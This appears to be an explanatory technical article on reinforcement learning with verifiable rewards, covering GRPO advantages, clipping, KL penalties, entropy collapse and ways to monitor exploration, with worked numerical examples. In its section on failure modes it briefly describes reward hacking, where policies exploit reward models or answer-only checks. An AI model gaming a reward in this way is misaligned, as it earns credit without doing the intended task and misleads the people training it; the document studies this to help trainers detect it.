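# Exploration, stability and reward gaming in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

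## How models are trained on automatically checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the successful ones become more likely. Nobody needs to supply a worked solution. Developers use RLVR mostly for mathematics, programming and other tasks with a definite answer. It is a central technique behind reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

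The name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. An older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, scores each response with a reward model, a second neural network that predicts which responses people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced the reward model with a function that checks the answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise. The training set held about 30,000 prompts, half of them mathematics problems and half instructions with constraints that a program can test. Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reported the same idea at a much larger scale. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without first showing it any worked solutions, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose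 from 15.6% to 77.9%.

This kind of training has an inherent weakness because the model learns only from responses it happens to produce. As some ways of answering become more probable, others grow rarer, and a solution that is never sampled can never earn a reward. Researchers use the term "exploration" for keeping such alternatives likely enough to be sampled. Whether a trainer can increase exploration without making training break down depends on the details of the update rule, nearly all of which appear in a single training step.

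### Sampling a group and checking it

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the sampling program draws one token according to these probabilities. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities. A rollout is one complete response sampled from the policy during training.

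Each training step begins with a batch of prompts, and the policy generates a group of rollouts for each prompt. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm most of this work now builds on, used 64 rollouts per question. *DeepSeek-R1* used 16, as did *DAPO* (2025), an openly published training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

The verifier then checks each rollout and returns a reward. For mathematics, it usually extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one; for code, it runs the program against test cases. Extracting an answer is not trivial, because the same number can be written in many ways. *DAPO* avoids this problem by rewriting its questions so that every answer is an integer. For example, if the original answer had the form (a + √b)/c, the answer to the rewritten question is a + b + c.

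Checks like these assess only the outcome, so any derivation that reaches the right number earns the same reward, even a faulty one that does so by luck.

### From rewards to advantages

A reward means little until there is something to compare it with. A correct answer to a problem that the policy always solves is no reason to change anything, while a correct answer to one that it nearly always fails is worth reinforcing. Algorithms therefore work with an advantage, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm before RLVR, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, drops that network and compares each rollout with the others in its group:

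advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a prompt gets eight rollouts, and the two correct ones receive a reward of 1 while the six wrong ones receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25. The squared deviations add up to 2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25² = 1.5, so the standard deviation is √(1.5/8) = 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. The size of the reward doesn't affect the advantages. *DAPO* gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the formula returns the same two numbers.

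Every token in a rollout receives that rollout's advantage. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that the method does not judge individual reasoning steps. An unnecessary step in a correct solution gets +1.73, and the sound steps in an argument with a mistake in its last line get −0.58. These errors in credit should partly cancel over many rollouts, but the signal in any one update is coarse.

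Correct rollouts are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. If one rollout out of eight is correct, it gets +2.65 and the others get −0.38. If four are correct, the correct ones get +1 and the others −1. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the division by the standard deviation as a bias towards questions whose answers vary little in correctness. It adds that removing the division gives less weight to hard questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the ones the model learns most from.

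In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that for right-or-wrong rewards, before clipping and penalties, the whole update for a prompt equals a direction (towards the correct rollouts and away from the wrong ones) multiplied by the group's standard deviation. This multiplier is 0.33 for one correct rollout in eight, 0.43 for two and 0.5 for four. It is zero when none or all eight are correct, because every advantage is then zero. Such a group takes as much compute to generate as any other but provides no learning signal, so *DAPO* uses dynamic sampling, which draws extra prompts and drops those whose rollouts are all correct or all wrong.

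### Updating in minibatches

The learning algorithm now computes a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that tokens with positive advantages become more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. Generating rollouts takes a lot of compute, so trainers usually make several smaller updates from each batch. Both *DeepSeek-R1* and *DAPO* generate 8,192 rollouts at a time, split them into 16 minibatches of 512, and make one update per minibatch.

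The first update uses rollouts from the current policy. That update changes the policy, so the second minibatch holds text from a slightly older version, and by the sixteenth the text comes from a version fifteen updates old. An update is off-policy when its rollouts come from an older or slightly different policy. To correct for the difference, the algorithm computes an importance ratio for each token, which is its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. A token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.13 has a ratio of 1.3. The algorithm multiplies the advantage by this ratio, which reweights old samples to stand in for new ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that this correction can make the estimate very noisy once the two policies have drifted apart.

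PPO's answer to the drift is clipping, and GRPO inherits it. In the form that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, gave it, each token contributes

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage )

and the algorithm tries to make the average of these contributions as large as possible. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the interval with the nearest end of it. A common value of ε is 0.2, which sets the bounds at 0.8 and 1.2. Some systems choose the two sides separately and write the upper clipping bound as 1 + ε_high and the lower one as 1 − ε_low.

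The minimum makes the rule lopsided in a way that is easy to misread. Here are its four cases, with the two advantages from the example above and ε = 0.2:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.73 | 1.3 (token now likelier) | 2.25 | 2.08 | zero |
| +1.73 | 0.7 (token now less likely) | 1.21 | 1.39 | kept |
| −0.58 | 0.7 (token now less likely) | −0.40 | −0.46 | zero |
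| −0.58 | 1.3 (token now likelier) | −0.75 | −0.69 | kept |

In the first row, the smaller term is the clipped one, 2.08. It stays the same however far the ratio climbs, so the token has no gradient. The same happens in the third row for a token that training is making less likely. In both rows, the token's probability has already moved in the intended direction and the ratio has passed the bound. In the second and fourth rows, the probability has moved the wrong way, so the unclipped term is smaller and the gradient pushes the probability back. When the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, the two terms are equal and clipping has no effect.

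*Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026) separates the ratio's two roles, which are to switch off a token's gradient at the bound and to multiply any gradient that remains. In the fourth row, the multiplier has no upper limit, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 receives five times the gradient it would at a ratio of 1.

The original evidence for clipping came from simulated robots. Schulman and colleagues trained small networks on seven control tasks, three runs each, and scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any other restraint, the average score was −0.39, largely because one task went very badly. With clipping at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the averages were 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. The default of 0.2 for language models comes from these experiments. Because they used tiny networks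 to control joint movements, they give little reason to prefer that value for language models.

### What clipping leaves free

At the first minibatch the current policy and the sampling policy are the same, so every ratio is 1 and clipping can have an effect only from the second update onwards. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch, so the clip in its published formula should have had no effect on its training. Tuning ε in such a set-up changes nothing. Mao and colleagues point out that the ratios start at exactly 1 only if the program computes the old and new probabilities in the same way at the same parameters. The *Tulu 3* team therefore switched off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the ratios could start far from 1 and the algorithm might clip tokens before the model had learned anything.

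Clipping also does not cap a token's probability. Liu (2026), in *The Clipping Function in PPO*, shows that with a positive advantage, every ratio from 1 + ε upwards gives the same objective value, so raising the ratio further neither improves nor worsens the objective. If ε is 0.2, a token with a ratio of 1.19 still has its full gradient, and the next update may carry it to 1.4, where it can stay. A token with no gradient of its own can also move, because all tokens share the same network and an update for other tokens in other rollouts may raise this one too. According to Liu, ratios stay moderate in practice because they start at 1, the pushes from good and bad samples interact in the shared network, and the same token often gets advantages of both signs. Analyses sometimes treat the bound as hard anyway. Chen and colleagues, describing how upper clipping treats likely and unlikely tokens,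 write that it keeps the ratio at or below 1 + ε. This simplifies the algebra but is only roughly true of a real run.

The clipping bound also moves with each new batch, because the sampling policy is reset to the latest version. A token whose probability rises 20% in every step is therefore about six times as likely after ten steps. Clipping slows the policy's change without limiting the total change.

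### Staying near the starting model

A different term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, can limit how far the current policy moves from a reference policy, usually a frozen copy of the model from before training. The penalty subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence between the two policies from the objective. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when they are identical. If the reference gives two tokens 50% each and the current policy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37.

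How much the penalty restrains the policy depends on its coefficient. *DeepSeekMath* set it to 0.04, so the 0.37 becomes a penalty of about 0.015, compared with advantages of around 1. *DeepSeek-R1* set it to 0.001 and replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps.

*DAPO* has no KL penalty. Its team argues that the penalty belongs in training on human preferences, where the aim is to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from where it began. A model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from its starting point, which the penalty discourages. The argument is plausible, but the paper's step-by-step comparison of techniques does not measure the effect of removing the penalty.

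### Measuring variety and success

Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token. It equals −Σ p ln p, summed over the vocabulary, where p is each token's probability. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4 = 1.39. If one of them has 97% and the others have 1% each, it is 0.17. A policy with zero entropy is deterministic. Training logs usually show the average entropy over all positions in the rollouts. Low entropy is not evidence that an answer is correct, because a policy can also assign high probability to wrong tokens.

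Two common measures of success, mean@k and pass@k, can give different results. Mean@k is the average accuracy over k attempts per problem, and pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. *DAPO* reports mean@32 on the AIME, which is sensible because the test has 30 problems and one lucky answer would raise the score from a single attempt by more than three points. To see how the measures differ, suppose two policies each make four attempts at two problems. The first policy solves one problem every time and never solves the other, while the second policy solves each problem twice. Both have a mean@4 of 50%, but pass@4 is 50% for the first policy and 100% for the second.

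Estimating pass@k from exactly k attempts gives a noisy result. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) instead draws a larger number of attempts, n, counts the c correct ones, and computes the chance that k attempts chosen at random from the n include at least one correct one: 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For two correct out of eight and k = 4, this is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Plugging the 25% success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ gives 68%, but the paper shows that this method is biased. The paper's model, Codex, solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one sample each and 70.2% with a hundred.

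Comparing majority-vote accuracy with pass@K helps show what training has changed. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved the accuracy of the majority answer among K samples but left pass@K unchanged. The paper interpreted this as evidence that training had made correct answers more reliable without enabling the model to solve more problems.

### Three ways to fail

Exploration collapse is the policy's loss of variety during training, to the point where useful alternatives no longer appear among the samples. Falling entropy is the usual symptom. *DAPO* reports collapse in its first runs, where some groups consisted of nearly identical responses. Responses in such groups tend to receive the same reward, and GRPO gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, so a collapsed policy also loses signal that might have changed it.

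Training is unstable when updates grow too large or too noisy and performance falls. One form of instability is entropy explosion, in which probability spreads to poor tokens and the output becomes incoherent. Reward gaming, or reward hacking, means earning the verifier's reward without doing the intended task. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen policies exploit them at scale. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but a model can still game a rule that checks only the final answer. Over-optimisation means training past the point where a higher reward means better performance on the intended task.

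A trainer has to avoid all of these problems in the same run, but the remedies conflict. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that a low clipping bound removes the gradients of many tokens, which hurts performance, while a high one may make training unstable. More varied sampling also causes trouble when the checker is imperfect, because it produces wrong responses that the checker accepts, and the algorithm reinforces those as readily as correct ones.

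## Why training stops trying unlikely tokens

A policy can lose correct ways of solving a problem even if the verifier never makes a mistake and the algorithm never clips a token. The cause is the policy gradient, the basic update that both PPO and GRPO refine. An example with three tokens shows this.

### A rewarded token that becomes less likely

Suppose that at one position in a solution the policy has three tokens to choose from. The common token has a probability of 0.90 and leads to a correct answer. The wrong token has 0.09 and leads to an incorrect one. The rare token has 0.01 and also leads to a correct answer. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.90 + 0.01 = 0.91. Both correct tokens therefore have an advantage of 1 − 0.91 = +0.09, and the wrong token has 0 − 0.91 = −0.91. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would enlarge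 all three by the same factor.)

A language model does not store these probabilities. It computes a score for each token, called a logit, and the softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each result by their total. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, show that if every logit can move independently, one step of the exact policy gradient changes it by

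change in logit = learning rate × probability × advantage

"Exact" here means averaged over everything the policy might have sampled. With a learning rate of 1, the step looks like this:

| Token | Probability | Advantage | Change in logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 0.90 | +0.09 | +0.0810 | 0.9131 |
| Wrong | 0.09 | −0.91 | −0.0819 | 0.0776 |
| Rare, correct | 0.01 | +0.09 | +0.0009 | 0.0094 |

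The rare token's logit rises, but its probability falls by about 6%. Because the softmax divides by the total, a token gains probability in a small step only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average. That average is 0.90 × 0.0810 − 0.09 × 0.0819 + 0.01 × 0.0009 = 0.0655, far more than the rare token's rise of 0.0009. The expected reward still rises from 0.91 to 0.922, so the reward curve would look normal.

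Real training samples tokens instead of averaging over all of them. Splitting the average into its samples shows where the loss comes from:

| Token sampled | How often | Effect on the rare token's log-probability | Share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, correct | 90% | −0.008 | −0.0074 |
| Wrong | 9% | −0.654 | −0.0588 |
| Rare, correct | 1% | +0.162 | +0.0016 |

Most of the rare token's loss happens when the algorithm penalises the wrong token. The penalty raises the other logits in proportion to their probabilities, by 0.819 for the common token and 0.009 for the rare one, so the common token gains all the probability the wrong token loses, plus some of the rare token's. The rare token gains only when the policy samples it, once in a hundred tries. If the trainer repeats the exact update in small steps until the wrong token's probability falls to 0.9%, the rare token's falls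 to about 0.3%.

Trying the rare token less often does no harm on this problem, because the common token works. But the same network chooses tokens for every problem, and the rare approach may be the only one that succeeds on a harder problem.

### When entropy falls and when it rises

Entropy in the example drops from 0.358 to 0.325. Cui and colleagues derive a general rule for such changes:

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log-probability, change in logit)

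The covariance is taken over the tokens at one position, weighted by their probabilities. It is positive when likely tokens tend to get larger logit increases. Substituting the logit rule above turns the right-hand side into −η Cov(log π, π × A), where η is the learning rate, π is the token's probability and A is its advantage. For the three tokens, the predicted fall is 0.0335 and the actual fall is 0.0325.

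People usually quote a simpler version, −η Cov(log π, A), which holds for the natural policy gradient. That method rescales the update so that each logit changes by the learning rate times the advantage, whatever the token's probability. The logits of both correct tokens in the example would then rise by 0.09, and their probabilities would grow at the same relative rate, so the common one would not crowd out the rare one. Entropy would still fall because the wrong token would become less likely, so falling entropy alone does not prove that useful alternatives are disappearing. Cui and colleagues note that the natural gradient requires too much computation for routine use on language models.

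In both versions, entropy rises when the covariance is negative, which happens when likely tokens do badly or unlikely ones do well. If only the rare token in the example were correct, the same learning rate would raise entropy by about 0.0023, a fifteenth of the fall in the original case. The rise is small because the ordinary gradient changes a rare token's logit so little.

The derivation assumes that each context has its own logits, while a real network shares parameters across contexts. It keeps only first-order terms, so it is accurate only for small steps. It also leaves out clipping and ignores that an updated policy generates different text, which changes the contexts it is trained on.

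### How well the rule fits real runs

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming. On average, 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. To test the covariance rule, they trained Qwen2.5-7B without clipping and treated each whole response as a single action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve resembled that of the entropy loss. It was larger on easy prompts, where the model's most likely responses are usually right, and smaller on hard ones.

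A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, the 0.02% of tokens with the highest covariance averaged 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens. The paper's two remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act only on these high-covariance tokens.

Other measurements support an imbalance more clearly than they support the formula. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, compared ordinary GRPO, which made eight updates per batch, with a version that made only one and so could not clip anything. In both, entropy started near 0.25, fell sharply within 50 steps and ended close to zero. Using a related first-order estimate, they found that updates that lower entropy outweighed those that raise it, most of all in those first 50 steps. The comparison shows that entropy can collapse without clipping,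 although clipping can make the collapse worse.

*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found less support for the rule. It compared the covariance with the measured entropy change step by step and found generally weak rank correlations. It suggests this is because the theory assumes plain gradient descent, while real training uses a different optimiser. Chen and colleagues give a case where the formula fails. If rewards are random, advantage is unrelated to probability, so the covariance is zero and entropy should stay constant, but it changed in their clipped runs.

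*Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (YSS, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement when a first-order estimate is summed over the whole run. In four settings, the sum's rank correlation with measured entropy was between 0.76 and 0.95. However, summing smooths out the noise of single steps, and any two curves that drift in the same direction will correlate well. Entropy in these runs rose sharply as reward collapsed, which rules out a general law that RLVR lowers entropy. The configurations were chosen because they collapse, so the runs don't show how common this is. The covariance rule is best used to explain which updates raise or lower entropy, and a trainer who needs the actual value should measure it.

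### The loop, and how a policy gets out of it

The crowding-out in the example reinforces itself. A rarely sampled token gets few updates of its own, while updates to other tokens keep lowering its probability, so the policy samples it even less. If 16 rollouts each pass through the position once, a token with a probability of 1% has a 15% chance of appearing at least once. At 0.1% the chance is 1.6%, and at 0.01% it is 0.16%.

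*Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a formula for the expected improvement in one step. In this formula, probability on correct but unsampled tokens reduces the improvement, and this can become the main obstacle when most of the policy's probability is on incorrect tokens. Drawing more rollouts helps only to a point, because some correct solutions are too unlikely to appear even in a large sample.

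A policy caught in this loop can in principle escape, because the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If only the rare token in the example were correct, the exact gradient would always increase its probability. At a probability of 1%, one step with a learning rate of 1 would make the token 1.8% likelier in relative terms. At 0.01%, the same step would add only 0.018%, so a token a hundred times rarer recovers a hundred times more slowly. That is too slow to be practical, and with a finite number of samples there may be no signal at all, because the advantages are zero when every rollout in a group fails.

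Cui and colleagues estimated the resulting performance ceiling by fitting validation performance R to entropy H with the curve R = −a × exp(H) + b, where a and b depend on the model and the data. On this curve, R reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy falls to zero. After fitting the curve to the first 36 training steps, they predicted performance over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. They found this relationship in runs that did not try to control entropy, and they note that work with other models or with off-policy data has seen different patterns. The fit doesn't show that raising entropy would raise the ceiling.

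A policy that has stopped trying unlikely tokens may still sample one by chance. If that token appears in the only correct rollout out of 16, the rollout gets an advantage of +3.87, which strongly increases the token's probability. More steps on the same easy prompts will mostly make unlikely tokens even rarer, but harder prompts help when the policy's most common approach fails on them and an alternative sometimes succeeds, because the covariance then turns negative. Success with an approach on one problem can also make it more likely on another, because the network uses the same parameters for both. The trainer can also sample more widely, add a term that stops a token's probability from shrinking, or steer the policy towards particular strategies, as *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* does.

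*Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined positions where a trained model's predictions differed strongly from those of its base model, and found that the trained model's top token had rarely been very improbable before training. Raising the upper clipping bound made training promote very improbable tokens more often, but such promotions remained rare. RLVR seems mostly to choose among tokens that were already plausible under the base model, which makes it harmful to lose those options early.

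### Too much influence or too little?

Rare tokens get few updates, but they can still dominate training because their gradients are large. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under mild assumptions about the network, the size of the gradient from one sampled token lies between two bounds proportional to 1 − π, where π is the token's probability. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore produce a gradient roughly a hundred times as large as one with a probability of 0.99 and the same advantage.

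In their main experiment, the team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Knights and Knaves puzzles, which involve working out which characters always lie and which always tell the truth. They sorted tokens into four bands by probability and made single updates on ten random batches. Updating only the tokens below 0.25 produced almost the same pattern of changes as updating all of them. It also changed the probabilities of tokens above 0.75 more than updating those tokens directly did. In a full update, slightly fewer than half of the tokens above 0.75 with a positive advantage became likelier, even though a positive advantage is meant to raise a token's probability.

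The paper offers two remedies. Advantage Reweighting multiplies each token's advantage by α × π + (1 − α), where π is the token's probability. With α = 0.3, a very unlikely token keeps about 70% of its advantage and a near-certain one keeps nearly all of it. Low-Probability Token Isolation, or Lopti, updates tokens with probability below 0.5 first and the rest afterwards, so that the second update can correct the side effects of the first. On the puzzles, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the reported improvements over GRPO were 35.9% for reweighting, 38.5% for Lopti and 46.2% for both together. The gains in mathematics were much smaller. With one training set, the average score rose from 38.98% to 40.01% with reweighting and to 39.59% with Lopti. With another, it rose from 39.83% to 41.09% with reweighting and to 40.66% with Lopti. On the puzzles, values of α outside the range 0.2 to 0.3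 could do worse than plain GRPO.

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, want to protect some of the same tokens. They focus on "reasoning sparks", words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "however" that can start a new line of reasoning. During GRPO training, the model stopped choosing these words when they were unlikely and used them mainly where it already gave them a high probability. The researchers attribute this to excessive penalties, which fall on a sensible "wait" in a failed rollout as well as on the mistake itself. Rewarding entropy in general did not help, because it also made irrelevant words such as "cost" and "fine" more frequent, and performance collapsed sooner than with plain GRPO.

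Their method, Lp-Reg, adds a penalty only when a sampled token meets three conditions:

- its probability is among the lowest in the batch (the lowest 1% for the 14-billion-parameter model and 0.5% for the 32-billion one);
- its probability is more than 0.02 times that of the likeliest token at the same position, since the method treats anything below this as noise;
- its advantage is negative.

The method then removes the noise tokens from the distribution, rescales the rest to sum to one, and penalises the policy's KL divergence from the result. The penalty grows steeply if the policy's probability for a remaining token approaches zero.

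On Qwen3-14B-Base, Lp-Reg with one update per batch averaged 60.17% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 57.43% for GRPO, also with one update, and 57.51% for the best competing method, which trains only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. These are the best scores from each run, which overstates every method's performance and makes a gap of under three points less certain than it looks. With eight updates per batch, Lp-Reg scored 57.08%, slightly below KL-Cov at 57.29%. A longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model stayed stable for 3,000 steps and used 81,204 GPU-hours. In the ablations, which are more informative than the ranking, preserving unlikely tokens helped only when the method was selective about which ones. Without the noise filter, entropy exploded and performance collapsed. Protecting the highest-entropy tokens instead of the least likely ones also failed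 to sustain exploration.

Separating the size of an update from its frequency resolves part of the conflict with Yang and colleagues. In the three-token example, sampling the rare token once raises its own logit by 0.09 × 0.99 = 0.0891, about ten times the 0.009 increase for the common token. But the policy samples the common token 90 times as often. A rare token can therefore have a large effect on the updates in which it appears and still lose probability over the whole run.

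The studies also define "low probability" differently. Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.25 or 0.5, which includes many ordinary words, while Lp-Reg acts on at most 1% of tokens and discards the least plausible. Both approaches soften the penalty on unlikely tokens, but Advantage Reweighting also weakens the gains of unlikely tokens that earn a reward, which Lp-Reg leaves alone. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) supports a middle position, confirming that gradients concentrate on low-probability tokens but reporting that excluding those tokens from training makes performance worse. Yang and colleagues found that excluding high-probability tokens is harmful too.

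*What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) offers another explanation, the number of updates per batch. Importance ratios vary most for unlikely tokens, so after many updates clipping removes more of their gradients and likely tokens dominate the update. When the paper retested the method of Yang and colleagues on mathematics, the method averaged 33.42% with two updates per batch and 26.47% with sixteen, while *DAPO* averaged 38.70% and 35.97%. Damping unlikely tokens seems to hurt when clipping already suppresses them. This explains why Yang and colleagues, who had used two updates, disagreed with the advocates of high-entropy training, who had used sixteen. It cannot explain the results of Lp-Reg, which did best with a single update, where unlikely tokens dominate most. Neither this paper nor Huang and colleagues compared Lp-Reg directly with Advantage Reweighting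 or Lopti.

Neither remedy would stop the rare token's decline in the three-token example. Advantage Reweighting with α = 0.3 slows that decline by about a quarter, but it slows the wrong token's decline by the same amount, so it acts like a smaller learning rate. Lp-Reg would set its noise threshold at 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 and discard the rare token as noise, because its probability is only 0.01. Huang and colleagues found that useful words are more probable on average than irrelevant ones, but concede that no threshold separates the two perfectly.

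## Checking whether a run still explores

The reward can rise while a policy loses useful alternatives, as in the three-token example. A trainer can watch for this with five measurements: token entropy, the share of groups with mixed outcomes, the share of clipped tokens, the number of distinct solutions, and pass@k compared with mean@k. Logging the first three takes almost no extra work because the training program already has the numbers. Counting distinct solutions and estimating pass@k require extra sampling, but they measure more directly whether the policy can still find a correct answer when its usual approach fails.

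### Token entropy

The average entropy in a training log can fall for a harmless reason. Yu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, split it by outcome:

average entropy = share correct × entropy in correct rollouts + share wrong × entropy in wrong rollouts

Suppose entropy averages 0.2 in correct rollouts and 0.5 in wrong ones. If accuracy rises from 30% to 70% and nothing else changes, the overall average drops from 0.41 to 0.29, even though rollouts of each kind are as varied as before. Wrong rollouts also had higher entropy than correct ones in all 12 of the paper's final models, and the gap was statistically clear in 10 of them when the team compared the two on the same questions. Logging entropy separately for correct and wrong rollouts distinguishes a change in accuracy from a real loss of variety, and it takes no extra compute.

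The paper's main experiment tested whether entropy predicts performance. The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on the same 8,000 problems, using six methods. Four of these, GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, were mentioned earlier. The other two are EP-GRPO, which adjusts advantages according to entropy, and GTPO, which limits entropy growth. The table gives three percentages: accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, when the model always picks its most likely token; pass@64; and the share of distinct solution strategies that remained after training.

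| Method | 3B accuracy | 3B pass@64 | 3B strategies kept | 7B accuracy | 7B pass@64 | 7B strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.6 | 92.8 | 100 | 36.0 | 94.8 | 100 |
| GRPO | 63.8 | 93.0 | 94.2 | 71.8 | 93.0 | 89.6 |
| DAPO | 64.4 | 91.2 | 91.1 | 77.2 | 92.6 | 88.8 |
| Clip-Cov | 65.4 | 93.2 | 96.0 | 72.8 | – | 93.5 |
| KL-Cov | 62.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 | 68.6 | 94.0 | 92.3 |
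| EP-GRPO | 61.4 | 93.2 | 99.9 | 73.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 |
| GTPO | 61.0 | 85.6 | 83.7 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 85.9 |

(The Clip-Cov figures at 7B come from a checkpoint saved before that run broke down.)

The methods' ranking by entropy did not match their ranking by accuracy. At 3B, Clip-Cov finished with one of the lowest entropies and the best accuracy, while KL-Cov kept more entropy and scored lower. GTPO drove entropy almost to zero early in training and still reached 61.0% and 71.0%.

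Some of the reshuffling is probably noise. Each method had one run per model size, and the paper's overall averages include two small AIME tests. On MATH500 the sampling error is about two points, so GTPO's rise from 36.0% to 71.0% is real, but its 0.8-point deficit to GRPO is within the error. GTPO also had the lowest reported pass@64 and kept the fewest strategies at both sizes. Its near-zero entropy was therefore a poor indicator of accuracy but a reasonable indicator of coverage (the range of problems the model can solve in many attempts).

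### Mixed groups and clipped tokens

GRPO learns only from groups that contain both correct and wrong rollouts. If a policy solves a prompt with probability p, a group of eight rollouts is mixed with probability 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸. That is 99% for p = 0.5, 34% for p = 0.95 and 8% for p = 0.01. A low share of mixed groups can mean that the prompts are too easy or too hard, so a run should log separate counts of all-correct and all-wrong groups.

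In one run, *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes over about 7,500 competition problems, and the prompts became too easy for the model. The share of groups with seven or eight correct rollouts out of eight grew from 16.0% to 64.3%. After the fifth pass, accuracy on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed near 72%.

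Dynamic sampling hides this trend because it keeps only mixed groups. Anyone who uses it should count groups before filtering, or log how many extra samples it takes to fill a batch.

The outcome counts do not show how the rollouts differ. Eight rollouts may use the same method and reach different answers only because some contain arithmetic errors. A group with no correct rollouts is also weak evidence that the policy cannot solve the problem. A policy with a 5% success rate fails all eight attempts 66% of the time, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 256 attempts.

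A sudden rise in the share of clipped tokens means the policy is moving far within one batch. The log should record clipping at the upper and lower bounds separately. Counting every ratio outside the bounds overstates clipping, because it includes tokens whose probability moved against their advantage, and those tokens keep their gradient.

A low share of tokens clipped at the upper bound is harder to interpret. The share is always zero when the trainer makes one update per batch. It can also fall because the policy has become confident. With an upper bound of 1.2, only tokens with a probability below about 0.83 can reach the bound. A token at 0.90 can rise to 1 at most, which is a ratio of 1.11. A collapsed policy may therefore show almost no clipping at the upper bound, which looks healthy in the log. The share also counts every token equally, whether it is a filler word or the start of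 a new line of reasoning.

### Distinct solutions

A right-or-wrong reward does not depend on how the policy divides its probability among correct solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, in a toy problem with three correct outputs, GRPO moved the probability onto the one the policy had preferred at the start. This loss of diversity would not show up in any measure of accuracy.

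To check whether a run still uses several strategies, someone has to sort its correct responses by strategy. Yu and colleagues did this with a judge model on a fixed set of 200 prompts, discarded solutions with invalid reasoning, and had people audit the sorting. They then computed the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over strategies. Four equally common strategies count as 4, but if one of them accounts for 97% of correct solutions and the others for 1% each, the effective number is 1.2. Methods that kept more strategies tended to have higher pass@64, with a rank correlation of 0.81 at 3B and 1.00 at 7B. These correlations come from only six methods at 3B and five at 7B, so they suggest a link but don't establish it. The measure also depends on how the judge model distinguishes strategies, and it can't be computed for problems that the policy no longer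 solves.

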